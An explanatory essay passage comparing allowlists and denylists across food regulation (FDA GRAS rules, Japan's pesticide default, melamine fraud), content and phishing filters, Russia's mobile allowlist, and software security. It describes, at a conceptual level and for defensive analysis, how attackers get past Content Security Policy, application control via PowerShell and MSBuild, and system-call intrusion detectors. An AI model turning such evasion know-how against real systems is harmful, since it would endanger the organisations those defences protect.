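In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, directed the FDA to explore closing this route, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026). Under the government's early description, the new rule would have nearly closed it. Food Processing's *New Details Emerge on FDA's GRAS Rulemaking* reported that covered uses would have counted as unapproved additives unless the company had notified the FDA.

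The proposal that the FDA published on 11 August 2026 is much milder. It would make notification compulsory, but a company could sell a substance before sending the notice and while the FDA reviewed it. DLA Piper's *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification program and expanded oversight of food ingredients* (2026) notes that failing to notify wouldn't make the substance unlawful. The FDA would consider the failure only when choosing what to investigate, so unreported substances would in practice still be allowed by default.

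Companies could file a shorter form for substances already on sale. In *A Regulatory Mirage*, a critique from the consumer group Consumer Reports, Ronholm and Hansen (2026) object that companies would have to give the substance's name and uses on this form but no safety data. They warn that companies would rush new substances onto the market in time to qualify. DLA Piper, which advises companies, encourages clients to do something close to that by finishing any pending conclusions for substances they expect to sell before the rule takes effect, so that they may be able to use the shorter form.

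Under the proposal, the FDA would also extend an exemption for trace amounts, which now covers substances that migrate from packaging, to substances that firms add directly to food. Ronholm and Hansen say the threshold would be 0.5 parts per billion of the diet and that PFOA, the old non-stick chemical, can do harm below that level. Traces of several substances could also act on the same organ and add up.

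The FDA may not have the power to require even a notice. It acknowledged in 2016 that it had no express authority to do so. Food Safety Magazine argues that Congress required notices for packaging materials and new supplement ingredients but never for GRAS substances, and that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) also predicts debate about whether the FDA could handle the volume of notices.

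In early December 2026 the rule was still a proposal, with public comments due by 9 December. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill that would have banned the sale of most unreported GRAS substances, but the governor vetoed it on 20 November, partly because she considered food ingredients a federal matter. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Thomas Galligan of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, wants them to require FDA review before sale, though President Trump could veto such a bill.

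### Japan's limit for everything else

Japan changed its default for pesticide residues in one step. Until 2006, it set limits for 283 farm chemicals, including some veterinary drugs, and none for the rest. An importer could therefore bring in vegetables with a large residue of an unlisted pesticide, even though a small excess of a listed one would have stopped the shipment. After inspectors found illegal residues in frozen spinach from China in 2002, the Japanese parliament changed the law, and the new system took effect on 29 May 2006.

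| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals with their own limits | 283 | 799 |
| Chemicals exempt as harmless | No list | 65 |
| Limit for any other chemical | None | 0.01 parts per million |

The default limit is equivalent to 10 grams of pesticide in 1,000 tonnes of food. With a limit of zero, every improvement in laboratory equipment would have made more food illegal. To avoid a huge backlog, officials based most of the new limits on international standards and on those of countries such as the United States and Australia, and treated the new limits as provisional until they could review each one.

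Japanese inspectors recorded about 1,500 violations in food imports in the fiscal year that began in April 2006, up from about 900 the year before. Residues accounted for much of the increase. Many of the shipments with residue violations would have been legal under the old rules, so the increase doesn't mean that food became more contaminated. The total was small compared with the nearly 1.9 million shipments that importers declared, but inspectors tested only about a tenth of those.

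The default limit hurt some farmers who had done nothing wrong. A pesticide may have a generous limit for rice and no specific limit for spinach, so if wind carries it from a rice field to the spinach next door, the spinach has to meet the default. Exporters with little testing capacity were also at risk. In 2008 Japan found excessive residues in coffee from Ethiopia, which had been sending about a fifth of its coffee exports there, and the trade collapsed. Contaminated sacks were one suspected source of the residues. Chinese farm exports to Japan also fell at first, as exporters held back shipments they weren't sure would pass.

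The default limit legally covers every pesticide, but a laboratory finds only the chemicals its tests can detect, so someone who used an obscure pesticide might still avoid detection. Testing therefore works more like a denylist, even though the rule is default deny.

### Melamine and the protein test

In 2008 Chinese milk dealers exploited a gap of this kind by secretly adding melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics and laminates, to milk. China already had a list of permitted food additives, and melamine wasn't on it, so nobody needed to prove that it was dangerous before banning it from milk. There was also no dispute about whether melamine was a food.

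They did so because buyers checked milk for protein with a test that measures nitrogen. Protein contains nitrogen, so the laboratory multiplies the nitrogen it finds by about 6.4 to estimate the protein. Melamine is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, so one gram of it registers as more than four grams of protein.

Suppose a dealer adds a quarter of a litre of water to a litre of milk that contains 30 grams of protein. The mixture has 24 grams of protein per litre, and a buyer might reject it. Adding about 1.4 grams of melamine per litre brings the protein reading back to 30.

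Some of this milk went into infant formula, and the melamine caused kidney stones in children who drank it. About 300,000 children fell ill, and the government attributed six deaths to the formula. Sanlu, the company at the centre of the scandal, had been exempt from routine government inspection because of its supposed record of quality. The government abolished such exemptions that September.

The additive list made the dealers' conduct plainly illegal, and courts punished it severely. But a list can't block an ingredient that nobody declares, and the test measured nitrogen as a stand-in for protein. China and other countries responded with limits and tests for melamine, which in effect added one entry to a denylist, so a dealer could still try another nitrogen-rich chemical. A more reliable test separates the protein from the milk first and measures only the nitrogen in that part, which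 excludes most small nitrogen-rich molecules.

### What approval costs

EU law gives EFSA nine months to assess an application and the Commission another nine to draft a decision, but the time EFSA spends waiting for data can be excluded. The EU approved the stevia sweeteners about 20 months after EFSA's favourable opinion in March 2010. The FDA had said in December 2008 that it had no questions about a purified stevia sweetener, so Americans could buy it almost three years earlier than most Europeans.

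A three-year delay like that is annoying for the manufacturer but fairly minor for everyone else, since shoppers had other sweeteners. It would matter much more for a medicine, which is probably one reason default denial causes so little public complaint in food.

Old approvals may be the more serious problem, because anything on an allowlist stays approved until somebody removes it. When the EU adopted its food additives regulation in 2008, it planned to carry existing additives over to the new list and have EFSA re-evaluate their safety. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2008/1333* lists the 2010 law that set up the re-evaluation programme. EFSA missed its deadline of the end of 2020.

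The United States has been slower still with some substances. The FDA banned Red No. 3, a dye that causes cancer in rats, from cosmetics in 1990, but its ban on the dye in food takes effect only in January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *NY Governor Vetoes State’s Food Safety And Chemical Disclosure Act* (2026) reports that potassium bromate, a flour improver, and propylparaben, a preservative, remain federally authorised, although California will ban both from January 2027.

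Approval lists also favour firms whose substances are already on them. A newcomer has to pay for studies, while an established product may have been approved on much older and sparser data. EU additive approvals are generally open to any manufacturer, so a firm that pays for the studies may then face competitors selling the same substance. Under the FDA's proposal, the maker of a substance already on sale could submit a short form without safety data, but the maker of a new one would have to submit a full notice. The FDA estimates that the rule would cost each affected small firm between $7,800 and $53,100, which it expects to exceed 3% of the firm's annual revenue.

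## What happens when users adapt to word and website filters?

Someone who wants to get past a word filter can invent a new spelling in seconds, and a fraudster can open a new website in minutes, whereas a food company may need years to develop a new additive and get it approved. Online filters therefore show how well lists work when new items take almost no time or effort to make.

### Forty spellings of one tag

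In 2012 Instagram began restricting tags that people used to promote eating disorders, blocking searches for some and putting warnings on others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found an average of about 40 altered spellings for each of 17 restricted tags. Posts with the altered tags drew 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, found that altered spellings in this community became more common over time.

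*Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (Georgia Tech, 2016) reports that posts under the altered tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than the wider community's posts did. The evidence doesn't establish the headline's further claim that the bans made things worse. People who bother to learn an altered tag are probably more committed than those who don't, so their posts might have been darker and more popular even without a ban. We also can't tell from the posts how many casual searchers gave up when a search returned nothing.

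The research team suggested leaving the tags searchable and first showing links to organisations that offer help. This would mean giving up on blocking, but users would have less reason to invent new tags.

### Does it help to match meaning?

AutoMod, the chat filter of the live-streaming site Twitch, uses machine learning, but in tests it behaved much like a list of slurs. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent it more than 107,000 comments from four research collections. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful ones. When the researchers took 110 hateful messages that had passed and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur, AutoMod blocked all of them.

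AutoMod also blocked 98.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to educate or encourage people. With some small changes of spelling or punctuation, the share of sensitive phrases it caught fell from 100% to 4%. The collections contain a lot of veiled hatred, so 22% isn't an estimate for ordinary Twitch chat. But AutoMod made both of the errors to expect from a denylist of words, blocking harmless messages and missing harmful ones.

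Language models that received Twitch's own guidelines as instructions did much better on hateful comments. Platforms are now moving toward language models, partly because Google is retiring Perspective API, an older tool that many platforms used to score comments. A language model can match the meaning of a message instead of its spelling, which should make it harder for users to get past filters by rewording their messages.

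Language models can catch the simplest disguises. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) wrote 20 false sentences about COVID-19, disguised each in seven ways by changing up to about half of the words, and asked seven language models whether the results were misinformation. Swapping letters for similar-looking characters had little effect. With half of the words respelled, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, still flagged more than 80% of the sentences. Code words worked far better, and replacing roughly two to four words, depending on the model, got half of the sentences through.

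A code word also hides the message from readers. When the researchers replaced a single word with an unfamiliar code word, GPT-4o-mini recovered the original only 40% of the time. The theory of strategic classification accounts for this drawback of disguise, which limits how far someone who wants a mass audience can go. The drawback is much smaller for a community that already shares a code. The experiment used models as stand-ins for human readers, and newer models may do better. Some of the misses also seem excusable, since a sentence that outsiders can't decipher can hardly misinform them.

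Evidence from platforms suggests that coded language is common but far from the only problem. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai. At least 11% had coded terms in their titles, captions or speech, but many of the others may have needed no coded terms to get past filters.

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces text it considers unsafe with hash signs. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about two million chat messages and found that Roblox had masked at least part of 4.3% of them. They also read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages Roblox had masked before. These users kept changing their wording, and their evasions became more refined. The hash signs probably helped, because they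 show at once which attempt failed, much as test messages do in Lowd and Meek's model. Hiding that information would slow down evaders, but a child whose innocent message was filtered would not know why nobody had answered.

The Roblox study also shows that matching on meaning can produce many false alarms. To find unsafe conversations, Kaushik and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, and first tested it on 2,000 conversations they had labelled by hand. It found 71% of the unsafe ones, but more than two thirds of the conversations it flagged were safe. That was acceptable for researchers who planned to read the results, but a platform that blocked messages on this basis would frustrate many children whose conversations were safe.

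Even a well-informed reader has trouble avoiding false blocks, because the same word can be an insult from one person and a sign of friendship from another. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight current systems and Perspective API on three slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. None reliably matched community members' judgements, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Models built specially for moderation did little better than general ones.

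Language models also lag behind new vocabulary, because users can turn an ordinary word into an insult after a model's training has ended. *HALTT* (2026) describes earlier studies in which both fixed word lists and trained models fell behind as hateful vocabulary changed. Language models have made respelling much less useful, but code words still work and false blocks remain common. None of these studies compares a platform before and after it adopted a language model, so the overall improvement is unknown.

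### Websites that last ten minutes

Phishing sites imitate a bank or another trusted company to steal passwords. Most browsers check addresses against a denylist of such sites, but somebody has to find each site first. Scanners check the public logs that record new security certificates, and people report other sites. The operator of the list then confirms that a site is harmful and adds it. The site can keep stealing passwords until the new entry reaches users' browsers.

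The best-known list is Google Safe Browsing. Chrome used to keep a hashed copy on each device and update it every 30 to 60 minutes. But by March 2024, most unsafe sites existed for less than ten minutes, according to Google (2024). Even if Google lists such a site the moment it appears, a browser that updates every 30 minutes has at most a one in three chance of receiving the entry while the site is still up, and a browser that updates every hour has at most a one in six chance.

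Chrome therefore began checking unfamiliar addresses against a list on Google's server when the user visits them. The list can grow without taking up more space on people's phones. An outside company, Fastly, relays each request, so Google receives part of the address's hash but doesn't learn who sent it. The live check adds a short delay, though, and Chrome falls back on its stored list if the server doesn't respond. In *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, Google expected the change to block 25% more phishing attempts.

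That is a worthwhile gain, but live checks speed up only the last step, and recent evidence suggests that most of the delay now comes from finding and confirming sites.

### Scams missing from every list

From 1 to 28 October 2026, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026), in *ReDence*, used an AI agent to investigate newly certified websites. The agent explores a site, checks its claims against other sources and reports its evidence. The researchers confirmed 4,042 scam sites by hand and revisited each for up to seven days with four protection tools. The table shows the share of sites that each tool blocked:

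| | At discovery | Within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% |
| Site no longer available | 17.7% | 41.3% |

Together, the four tools blocked only 27.5% of the sites at discovery. The researchers immediately reported every site to all four operators, which may have improved the later figures.

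Coverage depended heavily on the type of scam. Of the sites that stole passwords, 61% were blocked by at least one tool, compared with only 17% of the others, such as fake shops and fraudulent investment schemes. Safe Browsing's median delay was about 30 hours for sites impersonating banks and 96 hours for online shopping scams. The old half-hourly or hourly browser updates would have added 15 to 30 minutes on average. Live checks therefore shorten the total delay for fake bank sites by less than 2%.

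These delays may differ so much from Google's ten minutes because the two sources count different kinds of sites. Almost 59% of the scam sites were still available after a week, but throwaway phishing addresses could easily make up most of the unsafe sites that Google counts. Most of the scams in the October sample were of other kinds, and a site had to stay up long enough for the agent to investigate it. Faster investigation would help far more than faster updates against a fake shop that stays open for weeks, though fast updates matter a great deal for a site that lasts ten minutes.

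Lists also differ greatly in speed. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found a median detection time of 42 days for phishing domains on the list of the APWG, an industry group. It also found that domains typically appeared on another list, Phishing.Database, 64 days after they appeared on the APWG's. Part of the 42 days may pass before any fraud, because a domain can sit unused or belong to a legitimate firm that attackers later hack.

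Operators could also gain time by matching features that sites share instead of individual addresses. One group of fraudsters often runs hundreds of similar sites, so a single rule can cover sites that nobody has reported. *PhishLumos* (2025) tested a system that writes such rules from one known address. The system found 77,391 further addresses, and at least one of 90 security scanners later flagged 80.5% of them. The study treats the remaining 15,000 or so as harmful sites that the scanners missed, but some could be innocent. A check against top-ranked websites found no false blocks, though mistakes would be more likely to affect small, obscure sites.

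False blocks seem much rarer here than in word filters. The October investigation covered 552,809 working websites and wrongly flagged only 12, partly because most websites look nothing like a scam. In an earlier test on 1,500 legitimate sites that offered products or services similar to those in the scams, the same system wrongly flagged 47.

### Russia's approved internet

The certificate log listed 21.7 million domains in those four weeks, or about 775,000 a day. Nobody could inspect them all in advance, so a filter that allows only approved sites has to block almost the entire web.

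Russia has used an allowlist on its mobile networks. Since May 2025 the authorities have repeatedly shut down mobile internet, citing Ukrainian attacks, including by drones that use the network. Outages in 2025 totalled 37,166 hours and affected roughly 146 million people, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Moscow residents turn to pagers, printed maps as Russia enforces internet 'whitelist'*. The "white list" keeps selected services available during a shutdown, which makes it less restrictive than a complete shutdown but far more restrictive than the ordinary internet.

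When the allowlist came into use in Moscow in March 2026, it included government sites, pro-government media, online marketplaces, mobile operators, the Russian social network VKontakte and Max, a messaging app that the state promotes. It did not include Telegram or WhatsApp, which have roughly 90 million and 100 million users in Russia. In Aktuálně.cz's *Ruský režim zavádí "bílé seznamy", lidem neočekávaně vypadává internet*, a member of parliament promised that the lists would cover 99% of resources, including banking and taxi apps. But the article also reports that for nearly two weeks, people in parts of Moscow couldn't check a map, order a taxi or send money. Part of that disruption came from the shutdown, before the list was working.

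Officials then added services in batches. The additions in April included Gazprombank, two chains of clinics, supermarkets, car-sharing firms and several large state companies, according to News.ru's *Минцифры России добавило несколько пунктов в белый список онлайн-сервисов*. By 12 November the list had more than 900 services. Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026) reports that the digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said the list had nearly reached its technical limit because of constraints on mobile operators. Google had earlier run into a similar problem when its denylist grew too large for some devices.

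The selection process favours large and well-connected services. The ministry chooses from popular Russian sites and from proposals by federal and regional authorities, and the security agencies must agree. A small shop or a foreign medical journal has little chance of being included, however harmless it is. The results have also been hard for users to predict. In October, AndroidInsider.ru's *Новые правила в белых списках* (2026) described phones on which half of the apps wouldn't open during a shutdown, and said it had been unclear why services were included until the ministry began clarifying the rules.

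Some people turned to tools that work without the internet. Aktuálně.cz reports that sales of pagers rose by 73%, two-way radios by 27% and landline phones by 25%. Sales of printed atlases and travel guides rose by 48% in a few days, according to The Kyiv Independent. Sales were probably low to begin with, especially for pagers, so these increases don't show that most people reacted this way. Many may have moved to approved services or waited until they were on a home connection, which the list didn't cover. Any growth in Max would also be hard to attribute to the list, because the government was separately restricting Telegram and WhatsApp.

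The list didn't end the need for a denylist either. In August 2026 the ministry began to act against approved sites that carried banned content, including advertisements for VPNs, which can give access to blocked sites. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that the ministry contacted hosting providers and web-protection services. Approving a whole site also allows whatever its owner adds later, so officials have to keep checking it.

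False blocks do less damage when a school filter admits only approved sites, because a lesson may need only a dozen sites, a teacher can ask for another to be added, and many pupils have a less restricted connection at home. Even a short list can leave room for misuse, as when pupils chat in shared documents.

### How fast should a filter change?

The three kinds of filter differ in what they match, how long new items wait and whom they wrongly block:

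| | Word filters | Lists of fraudulent sites | Approved-only internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of matching | A spelling, or a model's reading of the meaning | An address, or features shared by a group of sites | A site or service |
| Effect of the listing delay | New code words pass | New scams stay reachable for hours or days | Useful services stay blocked, often for weeks |
| Typical false block | A harmless message with a sensitive word | A small site that resembles a scam | Any useful service that nobody has approved |

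Faster updates help most with lists of fraudulent sites. Each listing forces the fraudster to get a new domain and attract victims to it, and rarely hurts anyone else. People can easily switch to a new spelling when a word filter blocks the old one, so updating the filter faster may mainly make new spellings appear sooner. It can also increase false blocks, since many code words are ordinary words that other people need. With an allowlist, faster updates restore useful services sooner but leave less time to check them.

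### Chat built from approved words

Users can express crude ideas even when a filter allows only approved words. Companies that make games for children have tried such filters. In the 1990s, one of them built a chat system in which children made sentences from menus of harmless words. Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007) recounts that the first 14-year-old to test it made a crude joke about a giraffe and a bunny within minutes. The company abandoned the system.

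Disney later went further in its online game Toontown, where children without special permission could choose only from complete, pre-written sentences. Two players could talk freely after exchanging a secret code, which Disney meant them to do in person. Some players instead passed the codes inside the game by arranging the furniture in their virtual houses. The approved sentences and pieces of furniture were harmless individually, but players could combine them to send messages Disney had not approved.

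A later version of the game lets players type, but only words from an approved dictionary. According to Toontown Rewritten Wiki's *SpeedChat Plus*, anything else comes out as an animal noise, and a separate blocklist applies. Both lists are needed because nobody can inspect every combination of approved words in advance. With 5,000 words, there are about 10³⁷ possible ten-word sequences. Designers can approve whole sentences instead, but then children can say only what an adult has already thought of.

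Default deny would refuse mostly legitimate messages, because most of what people say is new, at least in its exact wording, and nearly all of it is harmless. Waiting for approval would not solve this, since a reply in a conversation is usually useless by the next day, while a new pesticide can wait two years and still be useful. Filters on requests to AI agents have the same problem because people write those requests in ordinary language. An allowlist is more practical when a conversation has a narrow purpose, such as choosing a quest in a game, where a few dozen sentences may be enough.

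## How do approved programs and websites become a way through an allowlist?

Allowlists in software are especially exposed to misuse of the items they allow. A sentence on a children's chat menu can do little harm by itself, but a program that a firm approved for one small job may be able to open any file on a computer, send data anywhere or start other programs. An approved website may hold thousands of files, some of which outsiders helped to write. An attacker looks for an entry that can do more than its approver had in mind, or one that someone other than the approver partly controls.

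The best measurements come from web browsers, because websites send their allowlists to every visitor and researchers can collect them.

### Which scripts may run on a page?

Most web pages contain scripts, small programs that the visitor's browser runs. A script can read what the visitor types on the page and act in the visitor's name. If a site displays text from strangers, such as comments, without properly disabling any code in it, a stranger can insert a script into the page, an attack called cross-site scripting.

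Content Security Policy (CSP) is a second line of defence for when the cleaning fails. With each page, the site sends the browser a list of sources it may load scripts from, such as the site's own server, a payment company and an analytics service. The browser blocks scripts from anywhere else. It also blocks inline scripts, which are written in the page itself, unless the policy allows them.

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) tested how well these policies worked. The Google team searched an index of about 106 billion pages on a billion hosts (a host is a named server, such as www.example.org). Almost 1.7 million hosts sent a policy, but many were shops on the same few platforms that sent identical policies, so the team counted each distinct policy once. It then checked automatically whether an attacker who could inject text could still run a script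 despite the policy.

| | All policies | Policies meant to limit scripts | Strict policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct policies | 26,011 | 22,425 | 2,437 |
| Allow inline scripts | 84% | 88% | 0% |
| Approve at least one unsafe host | 76% | 79% | 42% |
| Give no protection | 94.7% | 94.7% | 51% |

The most common failure was a policy that allowed all inline scripts, which lets an attacker write a script straight into the page and ignore the list of sources. Site owners have an understandable reason for allowing them. *10 years of watching the web*, by the CSP monitoring vendor Report URI, explains that removing the permission requires knowing every inline script on every page, and that a wrong guess breaks the site.

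The strict policies are a fairer test of the allowlist because they contained neither this permission nor an entry that allowed every host. Half of them still failed, and 1,015 of the 1,244 failures involved an approved host that was unsafe.

### How a trusted host becomes unsafe

Some hosts build a script on request and include text the requester supplied, so the requester controls part of what the script does. Others store a popular library that takes instructions from whatever page it runs on, so an attacker who can add text to the page can add instructions. A browser may also run a response that was not meant to be a script, such as an error message that repeats part of the request.

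These features are usually harmless to the host. They become dangerous only when another site approves the host, and the host's owner may not know that any site has. Of the 15 hosts that policies approved most often, 14 had such a feature, though two of those 14 were unsafe only when combined with another permissive setting. Nine of the 14 belonged to Google.

Long lists were much less safe than short ones. The median policy approved 12 hosts, and the team got past 94.8% of policies of that length. This is less surprising given that, if each host had an independent one in five chance of being unsafe, 93% of lists with 12 hosts would contain at least one unsafe host. Fixing the worst hosts would not have helped much. The team could get past 68% of all policies using only the ten worst hosts, but if those ten had been fixed, it could still have got past 66% using others.

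A later version of CSP lets a site approve a single folder or file on a host instead of the whole host. This adds little security, because browsers stop enforcing the folder or file restriction when an approved host redirects the request to another address, and redirects are common on large sites. The standard makes this exception to protect users' privacy.

These results show that an attacker could have bypassed the policies, but not that anyone did. Weichselbaum and colleagues were also arguing for a new feature of their own. However, their automated checks covered only some of the known weaknesses, so the real share of unsafe policies was probably higher.

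### A token for each script

They propose approving individual scripts instead of hosts. Each time the server sends a page, it generates a new random token, called a nonce, and puts it in the policy and on every script that belongs on the page. The browser runs only scripts with the right token. An attacker can still inject a script from a host that the site uses, but can't guess the token. For a script that never changes, the site can list its hash instead.

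Approved scripts often load other scripts, which have no token, and blocking those would break many sites. Weichselbaum and colleagues therefore proposed a setting called "strict-dynamic", which lets an approved script pass its permission to the scripts it loads. This widens the list again, because if an attacker can influence the address from which an approved script loads another, the new script runs. A list of hosts might have stopped it. A cautious site can send one policy with tokens and another with hosts, and the browser will require each script to satisfy both.

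The team had tried both approaches on Google Maps Activities, a service with four million monthly users. It introduced a policy based on approved sources in February 2015 and had to make five major changes that year as the service evolved. The list grew to 15 long entries, and at least one was still unsafe. After switching to tokens and strict-dynamic, the team had made no further changes by the time of the paper.

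In this case, a narrower entry also took less work to maintain. Program hashes change with every update, but the server attaches the tokens automatically as it writes the page, so nobody has to keep a list of scripts up to date. The token shows who put the script there, which the attacker can't easily fake.

Tokens have spread since then, but most policies still don't use them. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, found a CSP on 170,057 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded on 13 June, up from 1,365 in August 2015. Of those policies, 24.7% used a token, 1.6% used strict-dynamic, and 46.8% contained the permission for inline scripts.

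Many of these policies don't try to limit scripts at all. Some, for instance, only forbid other sites to display the page inside their own. Among sites whose policies do have a rule about scripts, HTTP Archive's *Security*, a 2025 survey, found that about 20% used tokens, compared with less than 1% of such policies in the 2016 study, and about 10% used strict-dynamic. But 92% contained the permission for inline scripts. Browsers ignore that permission when a token is present, which still leaves around 70% of these sites with the permission and no token.

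### Approved programs and their updaters

On office computers, application control uses an allowlist to decide which programs may run. The list can approve programs by folder, publisher or hash, but each method has its own gap. Sedgewick and colleagues consider a publisher's signature combined with a hash generally the most accurate choice, but they warn that keeping such a list current through every software update can be a heavy burden.

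Most products reduce this burden by letting an administrator name trusted updaters. Any file that a trusted updater adds or changes then goes on the allowlist automatically. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Windows Defender application control* describes a similar arrangement for Windows. This is practical, but whoever controls the updater can also add files to the allowlist, so a computer that identifies approved files by exact hash is still only as safe as its updater.

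Attackers do target suppliers. HTTP Archive mentions an attack called Shai-Hulud 2.0, which reportedly compromised more than 1,000 packages on npm, a public library of code that many developers use in their own software. A developer who had approved one of these packages by name could have received the altered version as a routine update. Approving only the hash of the version they had checked would have blocked it.

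Browsers offer the same protection for scripts. A page can include the expected hash of a script on someone else's server, and the browser won't run the script if its contents have changed. About a quarter of pages used this check for at least one file in 2025. The check also blocks legitimate changes, so it works best for files that their owners never change in place.

### Why Microsoft adds a denylist

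A matching hash shows that a program is unaltered, but the program may still run whatever code someone gives it. Windows includes several tools that do this. Microsoft names PowerShell, which administrators use to automate work, and MSBuild, which developers use to build software, among the legitimate programs that attackers can exploit to get around application control. An attacker who can start one of these may not need to bring a forbidden program, because application control approves the genuine tool and may treat the attacker's instructions as ordinary data. Many products can check scripts as well as programs, but Sedgewick and colleagues note that some can only permit or block a whole class of scripts at once.

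A firm that approves everything Microsoft has signed also approves these tools. Microsoft therefore publishes a denylist to use inside the allowlist, and recommends blocking every program on it that the business doesn't need. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) urged organisations to test and apply the list. According to Microsoft's guidance, Australia's Essential Eight, a set of baseline security measures, requires the list at the upper two of its three levels.

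Windows also has a denylist, on by default, for drivers with known flaws. Drivers are programs that control hardware and often run with the highest privileges, so a flaw in a genuine driver can give an attacker control of the whole computer. Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows* explains that Smart App Control, a feature that blocks untrusted apps, enforces both denylists, with a few exceptions for compatibility.

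A denylist has less to cover here than it would on its own. Attackers can write new programs, but they can't normally sign them as Microsoft, so they have to choose from a set they can't enlarge. As in the set model, a denylist can do about as well as an allowlist when the set is closed and somebody knows which members are harmful.

The second condition is the difficult one, because researchers keep finding new ways to misuse old programs. BGInfo, for example, is a small tool that shows system details on the desktop. Microsoft recommends blocking its older, vulnerable versions but not the latest one, so the rule has to match the version as well as the name. In 2025, the security company Varonis found that a wrong version number in Microsoft's suggested rules had left a gap.

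### Do these lists prevent intrusions?

ASD frequently describes application control as one of the most effective measures against malicious programs. Sedgewick and colleagues expect it to do much better than antivirus software against previously unseen malware. Both are expert judgements, and public measurements of how many intrusions application control prevents seem to be lacking.

Comparing firms that use program allowlists with firms that don't could mislead, because firms that can run an allowlist probably suffer fewer intrusions anyway. Sedgewick and colleagues consider allowlisting most practical on centrally managed computers that run a stable set of programs, such as a public kiosk with only a web browser. They consider it generally unworkable in homes and small offices without central management, and they say it needs dedicated staff.

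Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* (2026) says that cross-site scripting's share of Google's payments to people who reported security flaws fell from 30% in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023, and credits Google's move to CSP. Helme founded Report URI, which has an interest in this explanation. Google could have made other improvements in those five years, and the share would also fall if payments for other kinds of flaw rose. The drop is large enough that tokens plausibly contributed, but it doesn't show how much.

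### When an attack looks like normal work

Some security tools learn a list of a program's normal actions and treat everything else as suspicious. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) examines one called pH, which monitors a program's system calls. During training, pH records the runs of six consecutive calls that occur in normal work. Afterwards, it counts any other run of six as a mismatch and slows the program down. The delay doubles with each recent mismatch, so ten of them make it about a thousand times longer.

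Wagner and Soto trained pH for two days on a program that serves files, using hundreds of downloads. It detected a ready-made attack on that program. They then looked for a version of the attack that pH would accept as normal. If A is the set of call sequences that pH accepts and M is the set that achieves the attacker's aim, such a version exists whenever the two sets overlap:

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

This is H ∩ A from the earlier model, with whole sequences instead of single items. pH evaluates each call using only the previous five, so the overlap is easy to search. Wagner and Soto's search program took less than a second.

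The attacker can also use almost any system call as harmless padding between the calls the attack needs. pH checked neither the details of a call nor whether it succeeded, so opening an ordinary file looked the same as opening the password file.

Even so, the first search found nothing, because the original attack used three calls that didn't occur in the program's recorded normal behaviour, and padding couldn't hide them. Wagner and Soto replaced that part of the attack, which opened an interactive session, with one that did similar harm by creating a hidden administrator account. The search then found a sequence with no mismatches. Eight of its calls carried out the attack, and more than a hundred others were padding.

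They tested only one program, one attack and one detector. They never ran the finished attack against a protected computer, although they checked the sequence with a related, stricter tool. They also assumed that the attacker could take over the program without triggering an alarm and could roughly predict what pH had learned, since the same software behaves similarly on different machines. The experiment shows that this kind of evasion is possible, but not how often attackers would succeed.

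The weakness should apply to any list of normal actions that leaves out the details that determine whether an action is harmful. An attacker may get a forbidden result by performing permitted actions with different details or in a new combination. A program that does many kinds of work gives an attacker more to imitate. But the three missing calls did force a change of plan, which is some evidence that a short list constrains attackers even when it doesn't stop them.

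Wagner and Soto advise keeping the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, and checking the details of each call and any errors it returns. But a more precise record will tend to flag more legitimate work, and security teams already get many alarms. Erbacher cites a survey in which 37% of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, 52% of which were false. A team with that many false alarms has good reason to add whatever caused the last one to the record of normal behaviour.

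### Three questions for each entry

Before approving an item, someone should ask what it can do, with which inputs, and who can change it. An office might answer like this for four possible entries:

| Entry | What can it do? | With which inputs? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any script from a large outside host | Read and alter the whole page | Requests that anyone can write | The host's owner, and sometimes its users |
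| A script with a fresh token | Read and alter the whole page | Whatever the site passes to it | The site, and the script's supplier if it loads from outside |
| PowerShell | Almost anything the user can do | Any commands | Microsoft |
| A trusted updater | Put any program on the allowlist | Files from its suppliers | The updater's maker and administrators |

An allowlist entry can be acceptable even if one of the three answers is worrying, as long as the other two are narrow enough. A script with a token is as powerful as any other script, but an outsider can't easily supply one. PowerShell fails because of its inputs. Hardly anyone can tamper with the program itself, so checking its hash would add little security.

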